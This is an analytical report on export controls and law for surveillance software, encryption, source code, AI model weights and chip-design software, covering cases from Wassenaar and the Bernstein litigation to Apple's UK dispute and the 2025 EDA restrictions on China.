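The members agreed on most of the changes in December 2017. They exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls, so researchers could report flaws and defenders could share information about attacks. They changed the wording from "operation" of intrusion software and communication with it to "command and control", which describes a spyware console more closely. They also excluded software updates that a device's owner has authorised, since a program that delivers updates can resemble one that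 delivers spyware.

Nobody had found a technical feature that separates a researcher's exploit from a spy's. The exemptions depend on purpose. A description of a flaw is exempt from the control when it is sent to the people who will fix it, but may need an export licence when it is sent to a company that will use it in spyware.

### The 2021 rule and its two tests

The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021, and they took effect the following March. BIS created a standing permission, License Exception ACE, which its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* explain. Exploits themselves remain outside the spyware entry, although military ones may fall under ITAR. Published tools are outside the EAR regardless of what they can do.

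The rules for controlled tools depend largely on the customer. Without a licence, American companies can supply banks, insurers, hospitals and their own foreign subsidiaries in any country not under a trade embargo. They can also supply most other private customers, but in countries that raise national security concerns or are under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, they can do so only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Sales to government customers generally need an export licence if the country is in "Country Group D", a set of lists that also covers nuclear, chemical, biological and missile concerns.

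A country's record on missiles is a poor guide to whether its police spy on journalists. Mexico is not in Group D, yet its agencies became some of the best-known users of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Another condition in ACE partly fills this gap. Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the tool will affect an information system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator, as police spyware normally does. Read literally, the condition requires an export licence for sales to French police as well as Mexican police, so it addresses the danger better than the country lists do.

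Many penetration-testing programs, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own systems, also contain encryption. BIS keeps these programs under ENC, which means exporters need a licence to supply them to government customers outside the 36 favoured countries. ENC likewise bars exporters from knowingly supplying such tools for unauthorised intrusion.

The control on network surveillance relies more on technical features than most controls do, and those features are clearly connected to mass surveillance. It covers systems that tap a national or large regional internet backbone, search the traffic for personal information and map the relationships between users. It does not cover ordinary firewalls or systems for a campus or a neighbourhood. However, BIS did not define precisely how large a network must be for the control to apply.

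In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need an export licence to receive American products. The department said it did so because the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. The listing could make it harder for NSO to buy American technology, but it did not directly stop the company from selling its Pegasus spyware.

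### The European human-rights test

The European Union also adopted Wassenaar's entries, but added a test for unlisted surveillance products. Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021, defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

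Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority says the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. National governments can extend the duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

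The European Commission proposed in 2016 that the EU create its own list of surveillance technologies. Some governments objected that a list unique to Europe would put European companies at a disadvantage. The final approach can cover new products that a list would miss, but it depends on companies checking their customers and on officials being willing to act. A national authority may hesitate to call a friendly government repressive, particularly if the seller is an important local employer.

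Concern for human rights is a political commitment, but the test is also specific about harm. Officials assess what a particular customer may do with a particular product, and they can use evidence such as court records and forensic examinations of infected phones. American encryption rules include no such assessment of a foreign central bank.

### How France and China restricted encryption at home

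Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but some governments have also restricted what their own residents can use. Until the late 1990s France had the strictest encryption rules of any large Western democracy. It had long treated encryption as war material, and a 1990 law required prior authorisation to supply or use encryption that kept messages secret. A 1996 law let people use stronger encryption if an approved third party held the keys, much like the key escrow the White House was promoting. In 1998 the government lifted restrictions on encryption with keys of up to 40 bits.

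In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced a change in policy, arguing that encryption had become essential for protecting private communications against electronic espionage. In March the government raised the limit on key length from 40 bits to 128, and a 2004 law removed the restrictions on using encryption, although suppliers still had to file some declarations. The weakness of 40-bit keys was already known in 1998, but France's leaders had since decided that spying on French companies was a greater danger than criminals whose communications could not be intercepted.

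China's 1999 rules let people use only commercial encryption products that the state had approved. The Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, sorts encryption by the information it protects. "Core" and "ordinary" cryptography are for state secrets and remain under tight state control, while citizens and companies may use "commercial" cryptography to protect information that isn't a state secret.

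The law requires import permits for some commercial encryption products that affect national security or the public interest, and it places export controls on some others. It exempts consumer products from both, much as the American mass-market provision does. It also guarantees foreign-owned companies equal treatment and forbids cryptography officials to demand source code. But the terms "national security" and "the public interest" leave officials wide discretion. China's Counterterrorism Law separately requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities decrypt messages, so being allowed to use encryption does not give anyone a right to keep secrets from the state.

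### Apple's Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom

Britain allows people to use any encryption they like, but the Home Secretary can order a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. Such an order is called a technical capability notice and is issued under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one.

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. Apple normally keeps the keys to users' backups and photos, so it can give the police readable copies when the law requires. If a user turns ADP on, the keys for most data are stored only on the user's devices, and Apple cannot read that data even if a judge has approved a police request for it.

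On 21 February 2025 Apple announced that it was withdrawing ADP from the UK, as AppleInsider's *Apple turns off data protection in the UK* reported. New users could no longer turn it on, and existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple wrote that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. Fifteen kinds of iCloud data, which Apple encrypts end to end by default with keys only on users' devices, were unaffected. British customers now had weaker protection than most Apple customers elsewhere, whereas under the Lotus Notes arrangement foreign customers had the weaker protection.

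A court filing indicated that the first notice would give the British government access to iCloud users' data anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American politicians objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had withdrawn the notice and issued another covering only "British users". Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes that outsiders do not know whether this means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

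ADP worked the same way before and after the American complaints. If the press reports are right, diplomatic pressure determined whose data the British government could demand. The government still had a serious reason for wanting access. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who compared access to iCloud with a judge's authority to let police search a criminal's home, and who said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it had used for years.

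Privacy International replies that hostile actors will exploit any weakness built for the police. The risk is real, but the government was asking for something close to what Apple already does for customers who leave ADP off. It is harder to decide whether the state may deny better protection to people who want it. A capable criminal can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them, so the people who lose protection are mostly those who rely on Apple's settings.

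Apple and a group of campaigners including Privacy International have each challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government refused throughout to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) excluded the campaigners from one part of the September hearing and both the campaigners and Apple from another.

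On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, the judges inferred that officials had authorised some of the earlier press briefings, and concluded that confirming the notice would tell Britain's enemies little new. They did not publish the notice's contents and have not yet ruled on whether it is lawful.

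That hearing was due in December 2026, but the parties now expect it in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. As of 21 November, ADP was still closed to new British users, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

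## Whether courts treat code as speech or as a device

Apple's dispute in Britain concerns what a government may order a company to do with its product. The American lawsuits over encryption raised the more basic issue of whether the government may treat a program as a machine. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require people to get official permission before they publish. Source code is a hard case because a programmer can read it to learn a method, but can also turn it into a working program with a few keystrokes. Requiring an export licence for source code looks like censorship if the code is speech, but like an ordinary control on equipment such as radar sets if it is a device.

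### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. The government did not stop the sale, although exporting the same text on a disk would have required a licence. Anyone abroad who bought the book could scan the pages and rebuild the program, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe did this with printed volumes of a later version.

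### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested this difference by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several ciphers. According to EFF's *Legal Cases*, the department replied that the book was in the "public domain" and outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk of source code from the book. The State Department (1995) confirmed on appeal that the disk was a "defense article" on the Munitions List.

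Karn sued. The State Department's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* stressed his admission that, after a few more steps, the code on the disk would be part of a working encryption program. This did distinguish the disk from the book, but anyone could remove the difference by typing or scanning in the printed code.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed that the encryption code on Karn's disk was speech, but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do, not for the ideas in it. He therefore applied a fairly lenient test, which the government passed. He also refused to second-guess the government's judgement that exporting the disk could harm national security, calling this a "political question" for Congress and the president.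 In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because responsibility for encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. Hash functions turn data into a short, fixed-length output from which nobody can work out the original, and programmers use them for tasks such as digital signatures. Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle to show that such a function could easily become the core of an encryption system, which he thought made the government's distinction absurd.

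Daniel Bernstein described his encryption method in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence for all three, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything as submitted, because he had left out the hash function.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone translates it into object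 code. They added that if "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removed constitutional protection, the government could one day license spoken commands to computers.

The judges then considered whether the rules had the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required for film censorship in 1965. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a quick court ruling, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress something. The export rules met none of these requirements. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

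Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein was expressing ideas, but argued that most people who obtain encryption source code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in discussing it. He added that the rules let people export articles with source code printed in them, which suggested that officials were targeting the code's function rather than its ideas. Nelson fairly described most users of encryption, but his description fits Bernstein badly, whose code did not work and whose purpose was partly to criticise the rules.

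The majority called their ruling narrow and wrote that much software "surely" is not expressive. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

### Junger's course website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed an export licence for four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but he needed one for an electronic copy if its code was controlled.

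A district judge ruled against Peter Junger's challenge to encryption export controls in 1998, finding that people overwhelmingly export encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that its practical function matters only when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

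Under the judges' test, intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. This is close to two of the conditions for a technical justification, a specific harm and a control that works. But the judges never applied the test. The Commerce Department had just freed most public source code in its January 2000 rules, so they sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules.

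### What the lawsuits left unsettled

The government eased the rules and so avoided a final decision on whether it could require an export licence for source code. Bernstein sought that decision by amending his complaint in January 2002 to argue that the new rules were still a prior restraint, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, after the government had said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

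In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, considered a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court treated the program, in source or object code, as speech when one programmer shares it with another. It still upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted the program's ability to decrypt films.

### The 2026 test for functional code

The most important recent ruling concerns 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for printing guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to send people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless they are licensed manufacturers.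 The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued over the law.

In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three judges unanimously rejected the idea that all code is speech. "Purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use is outside the First Amendment, they held, and anyone who claims its protection must show that the restriction affects the communication of ideas. Courts should look at:

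- the technical form of the code, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

The judges rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. They borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, noting that robbing a bank may be a good way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make it speech. They also worried that if all code were speech, laws against spreading computer viruses would be in doubt.

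The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had not explained what its files did or which ones the law covered, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the court found pure code unprotected, which overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided they can show that it is expressive.

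The appeals courts now disagree. A professor in Ohio who posts source code can rely on the Sixth Circuit's ruling that it is protected, while one in New Jersey, under the Third Circuit's approach, must first prove that the code expresses something. The Third Circuit's approach fits the facts better, since one person can learn from the same file that another uses as a tool. But it requires courts to weigh five factors, so programmers may not know before publishing whether their code is protected, and some will decide not to publish to be safe.

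Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards notes that a single justice can ask for a response, so this does not mean that the Court will take the case.

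### How far courts can review an export decision

Karn, Bernstein and Junger relied on the Constitution partly because they had few other options. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a violation of constitutional rights.

Congress kept most of this immunity when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts the Commerce Department's work under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies invite public comment on their rules and lets courts strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. If the maker of a satellite-image program believes that BIS ignored identical products on sale in France, it cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a judge whether BIS weighed the evidence reasonably.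 It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but both are hard to prove. These limits are also the background to the Legion LegalTech lawsuit over the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two AI models.

In American law, Judge Richey's phrase "political question" is about who should decide. A judge may leave a decision to the president even if officials made it on purely technical grounds. So neither the phrase nor this deference proves that export controls are political, though some people see the deference as proof.

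The government says judges lack the secret evidence and the expertise to assess a threat. *Too Many Secrets* (Stender, 1998) defended encryption controls from this point of view. Stender, a law student who had worked in signals intelligence for the Navy, conceded that the national security case was arguably not a legal argument in itself, but considered it the foundation for upholding the controls. His concern was reasonable, since revealing which foreign messages the NSA could read might have led the senders to change their methods.

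Secrecy and expertise are good reasons for a judge to be cautious, but they do not explain why Congress ruled out most judicial review of export controls. The British tribunal in the Apple case heard part of the evidence in closed session, and American judges read classified documents in surveillance cases. Courts also review technical decisions about medicines and pollution, usually giving weight to the regulator's expertise. Congress could have allowed similar review of export controls, but it made a political choice to let the executive branch decide quickly and with wide discretion in foreign policy.

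That choice makes it harder to find out whether a particular restriction was political, because BIS rarely has to give a court its evidence and reasons. It does not show that any restriction was political. In the Bernstein case, by contrast, the judges examined how the licensing process worked and found signs that cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear of upsetting the officials who would handle their next application.

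### Whether model weights are speech

The same argument has started again over model weights, the learned numbers that combine with a model's architecture to make a working AI model. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish or export them could be a prior restraint.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in the legal publication Lawfare adds that a government can restrict weights because they enable dangerous capabilities, without objecting to anything they express.

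Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that large language models themselves have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Restrictions on them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends the related claim that a model's output is speech rather than conduct.

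The table applies the Third Circuit's five considerations to Bernstein's program and to the weights of a typical language model.

| What a court would consider | Bernstein's Snuffle | A language model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Source code that programmers can read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| How people use it | Cryptographers study it | Most users run the model, though some researchers study the weights |
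| Who communicates with whom | A researcher with other researchers | Mostly a developer with users' computers |
| What it is for | To demonstrate a method and criticise a rule | To make the model work |
| What it communicates | The method and the criticism | Very little directly, although the model can produce text |

On this test, most weights look more like a device than Snuffle did. A researcher who publishes the weights of a small model so that others can check an experiment would have a better claim to protection as speech. Barthold's point about output does not settle whether weights are speech, because a machine that produces speech is still a machine. But the Constitution also gives some protection to the means of producing speech, even when they are not speech themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. A licence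 requirement for language models could face a similar objection, particularly if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's output.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. An obvious model is the set of protections the Ninth Circuit looked for in the Bernstein case: a deadline, a quick court ruling and the burden of proof on the government.

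The proposal would make it easier to tell a technical decision from a political one, because officials would have to show a judge their evidence. For export controls, Congress would probably first have to restore some of the court review that section 4821 removes. The proposal also risks leaving a regulator too little time to finish testing a dangerous model, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

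## Restrictions on chip-design and industrial design software

In May 2025, the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction within six weeks as part of a deal over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. American officials rarely have to explain an export control in court, but listed companies have to tell investors when one threatens their sales, so these events can be reconstructed from company filings.

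### What chip-design software does

A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They begin by describing how signals should move through the circuit and which logical operations should be performed on them. The software turns this description into a network of logic gates, decides where each gate goes and how the wires run, and checks whether signals will arrive on time and how much power the chip will use. It then produces a file of shapes that a factory uses to make the masks for printing the circuit.

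Each chip factory gives designers a kit with the specifications of its transistors, and the design software has to work with that kit. A customer therefore depends on the software supplier for updates as well as the original program.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of the Chinese design-software market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens is a German company that runs its design-software business from Texas and acquired much of it by buying the American company Mentor Graphics. Because US export rules apply to American products anywhere in the world, the US government can restrict all three suppliers without asking another government.

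### The 2022 control on gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch in which a part called the gate controls the current through a narrow channel. In a gate-all-around transistor the gate surrounds the channel completely, so less current leaks when the switch is off and engineers can make the transistor smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) called this design key to chips of the 3-nanometre generation and below. The bureau expected such chips to be faster, more efficient and better at withstanding radiation, which matters for military satellites.

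The August 2022 rule covers design software only if it is "specially designed" for developing gate-all-around chips. The software must also be specially designed either to turn a description of a chip's signals into a finished layout, or to optimise power or timing. Exporters need a licence to send it to countries marked on a published chart, which include China but exclude many American allies.

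All 42 Wassenaar states had agreed to the software control in December 2021, according to *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They included Russia, which invaded Ukraine two months later. BIS gave companies 60 days before the control took effect and invited comments on how to apply it.

BIS needed the comments because it was not sure which programs it had controlled. Suppliers sell EDA tools in modules, and BIS acknowledged that these differ by capability, not by the type of chip a customer designs. A program that routes wires on the newest chips, for example, may do the same job on older ones. BIS asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how "specially designed" applied to software that engineers also use for other chips, according to Export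 Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022).

Even so, the control comes closer to being technically justified than the geospatial rule did. BIS explained why the capability mattered to armed forces, and the other Wassenaar states agreed to restrict it too. The harm was still rather general, since faster and more efficient chips help almost everyone who uses computers.

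### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed an export licence for products classified as 3D991 or 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, describes these classes as EDA software and technology. They were lightly controlled before, and companies could normally send them to civilian customers in China without a licence.

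Siemens received its notice the same day and cut off access to both classes, as the company confirmed in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025) and withdrew its financial forecasts. It had reaffirmed them a day earlier, when managers told investors they had heard nothing from BIS (Finviz, *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*).

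BIS justified the letters by citing an "unacceptable risk" that the products would reach the Chinese military. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls this a novel use of is-informed letters, which had traditionally named particular customers. BIS now treated all of China as the risk. Software already installed in China could keep running, but the suppliers could not send updates or patches. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* reports that officials gave so little guidance on what was still allowed that the suppliers essentially stopped all their activities in China.

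| | Rule of August 2022 | Letters of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Software specially designed for gate-all-around chips | EDA software and technology in classes 3D991 and 3E991 |
| Customers | Anyone in the countries marked on a published chart | Anyone in China, and Chinese military users elsewhere |
| Exporters bound | All | Only companies that received a letter |
| Notice | Published rule, 60 days' delay, public comments | Private letters without consultation |
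| Other governments | Agreed by 42 states | The United States acted alone |
| Outcome in July 2025 | Stayed in force | Withdrawn |

China accounted for roughly 12% of Synopsys's annual revenue, according to Finviz, and Cadence's share was similar. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* gives analysts' average forecast of $830 million in Chinese sales for Synopsys's 2025 financial year. Synopsys's Chinese sales had already fallen 29% year on year in the last quarter it reported before receiving its letter, so the letters cannot explain the whole decline.

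### The exchange for rare earths

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The United States believed that Beijing was approving applications too slowly, breaking the spirit of a trade truce the two governments had reached in Geneva. *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), by the research firm Trivium China, describes the software restriction as a response to these delays. Trivium thought the restriction looked like a negotiating tactic, partly because a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive.

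American officials were fairly open about the exchange. On 9 June Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that once China's negotiators had shaken hands on a deal, "any export controls from the U.S. will be eased" and rare earth shipments would resume. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reports that he excluded Nvidia's most advanced AI chips from the offer. The same publication's *US-China Deal Signed to Ease Respective Export Controls, Lutnick Says* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying on 26 June that after China delivered the rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures".

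BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July with immediate effect, 40 days after the first one. Synopsys and Cadence began restoring access for Chinese customers, and Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had resumed sales and support. On the same day the government lifted a licence requirement on exports of ethane, a gas used mainly to make plastics, according to Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce*. It had imposed that requirement in the same few weeks as the letters. Ethane has no obvious connection with the military risk of chip-design software, so the pairing suggests officials chose both products for their value to China.

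Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied this. At a congressional hearing on 12 June, Representative Gregory Meeks asked whether he had approved any controls to strengthen the government's position in trade talks. Kessler answered that BIS based its controls on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". In a July letter to the Commerce Department, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that cabinet members had since contradicted him by calling restrictions on an Nvidia chip a "negotiating chip".

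Kessler's answer may be literally true, because getting rare earths for American factories is a foreign policy interest and the law lets BIS impose controls for foreign policy reasons. But that reading makes the controls a means of bargaining, which is the critics' main point. A source familiar with discussions inside the US government told reporters that the Americans had "escalated to de-escalate". CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, carried the remark, but Hassett and Lutnick had described much the same exchange in public.

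The restrictions show all four signs of a political choice. Officials used their wide discretion to act by private letter. They withdrew the letters although neither the software nor China's military had changed. They sorted customers by country. A German carmaker's design office in Shanghai needed a licence, but a Chinese civilian company's laboratory in Munich did not if no party to the sale was in China. Officials also lifted the restrictions in exchange for metals.

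BIS rescinded only the requirements in the May letters and left the 2022 control on gate-all-around software in place. Officials were willing to trade away the broad restriction but not the narrow one, which had a clearer technical basis.

### The security case and Cadence's guilty plea

The best argument for the letters comes from a criminal case that ended less than four weeks after their withdrawal. On 28 July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. The company would pay about $140 million in all, according to *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

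The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the Central Military Commission leads. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed an export licence to supply it.

Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, they installed hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. Cadence's records gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, while the campus was at 54 Deya Road. Some employees hid the customer's real identity from the colleagues responsible for export compliance,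 and those who made the sales earned commission.

Cadence admitted committing 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, involving products worth about $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Seventeen of the violations were software sales, which included products in class 3D991, a class the May letters also covered.

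The case shows that the software had a real military use and that controls naming individual customers have a serious weakness. BIS did not send Cadence a letter about Central South CAD Center until November 2021, more than a year after Cadence stopped selling to it. If the Chinese military can order through a company with an innocent name, the surest way to stop it is to require a licence for everyone in China. Foreign availability was also low, because customers had few good alternatives to the three main suppliers.

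The danger of disguised customers was the same on 3 July as on 1 July, so it justified keeping a broad control as much as imposing one. After the withdrawal, sales to the university still needed a licence, but BIS had given up the extra protection against buyers it had not yet identified.

A defender could answer that rare earths also matter to security, because weapons contain magnets made from them. Hassett put China's share of rare earths and magnets at "something like 90%" and warned that slow deliveries could disrupt American production. A government may reasonably accept more of one danger to reduce another, but engineers cannot calculate how many magnets justify the risk that a military university will get better design tools, so the decision is a political judgement, even if it is a good one.

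### The "critical software" threat and the rules of 2026

The bargaining resumed in October 2025, when China announced much wider controls on rare earths. On 10 October President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025), but he did not define "critical software".

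Later that month a White House official confirmed that the government was considering restrictions on a wide range of software. Bloomberg's *US Considers Broad Software Curbs on China, White House Says* (2025) also reports that Reuters had compared the plans with the restrictions on Russia and described them as a response if China did not back down over rare earths. When asked about software, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Everything is on the table."

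The controls never took effect, because the two governments agreed a new truce around the end of October. There was hardly any technical case to examine, since Trump had deliberately threatened a broad category of software and named neither a capability nor a military use.

The most important American chip rule since then concerns hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes, none of which is a new control on design software.

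One of them does affect chip designers. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is based in a country such as China. A Chinese firm with excellent design software may still struggle to get its chip made abroad.

### Have the controls helped Chinese suppliers?

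When Cadence announced the end of the restriction, it warned investors that affected customers might already have found replacements. The restriction also damaged trust in American suppliers. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025* reports that the effect on Synopsys outlasted the ban because Chinese customers hesitated to sign multi-year contracts. Synopsys's revenue from ready-made circuit designs fell by 7.7% to $428 million that quarter, though its managers also blamed problems with a major chip-manufacturing customer and their own planning mistakes.

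Chinese suppliers have since made progress. In November 2026 Huawei combined programs from several Chinese developers into a working set of tools and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The head of Phlexing, one of the developers, called it the industry's first successful integration of this kind. Phlexing's programs check, for example, whether a chip's power supply will work reliably.

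China's largest EDA company, Empyrean, is buying companies for technology it lacks. It plans to pay about $32.9 million for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in simplifying a chip's logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). Its other recent deals are meant to fill gaps in checking designs and in placing and wiring components (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*).

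The financial results suggest a slower change. Empyrean's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 566 million yuan, 12.95% more than a year earlier, but the company made a loss after spending almost three-quarters of its revenue on research and development. Its competitor Primarius grew by about 10% and also lost money, while Semitronix, which sells testing equipment as well as software, grew by almost 39% and made a profit. Securities Times' *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*, which gives these figures, still places Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens in a separate leading group. If the letters had made customers switch quickly to Chinese tools, Empyrean's sales would probably have grown faster.

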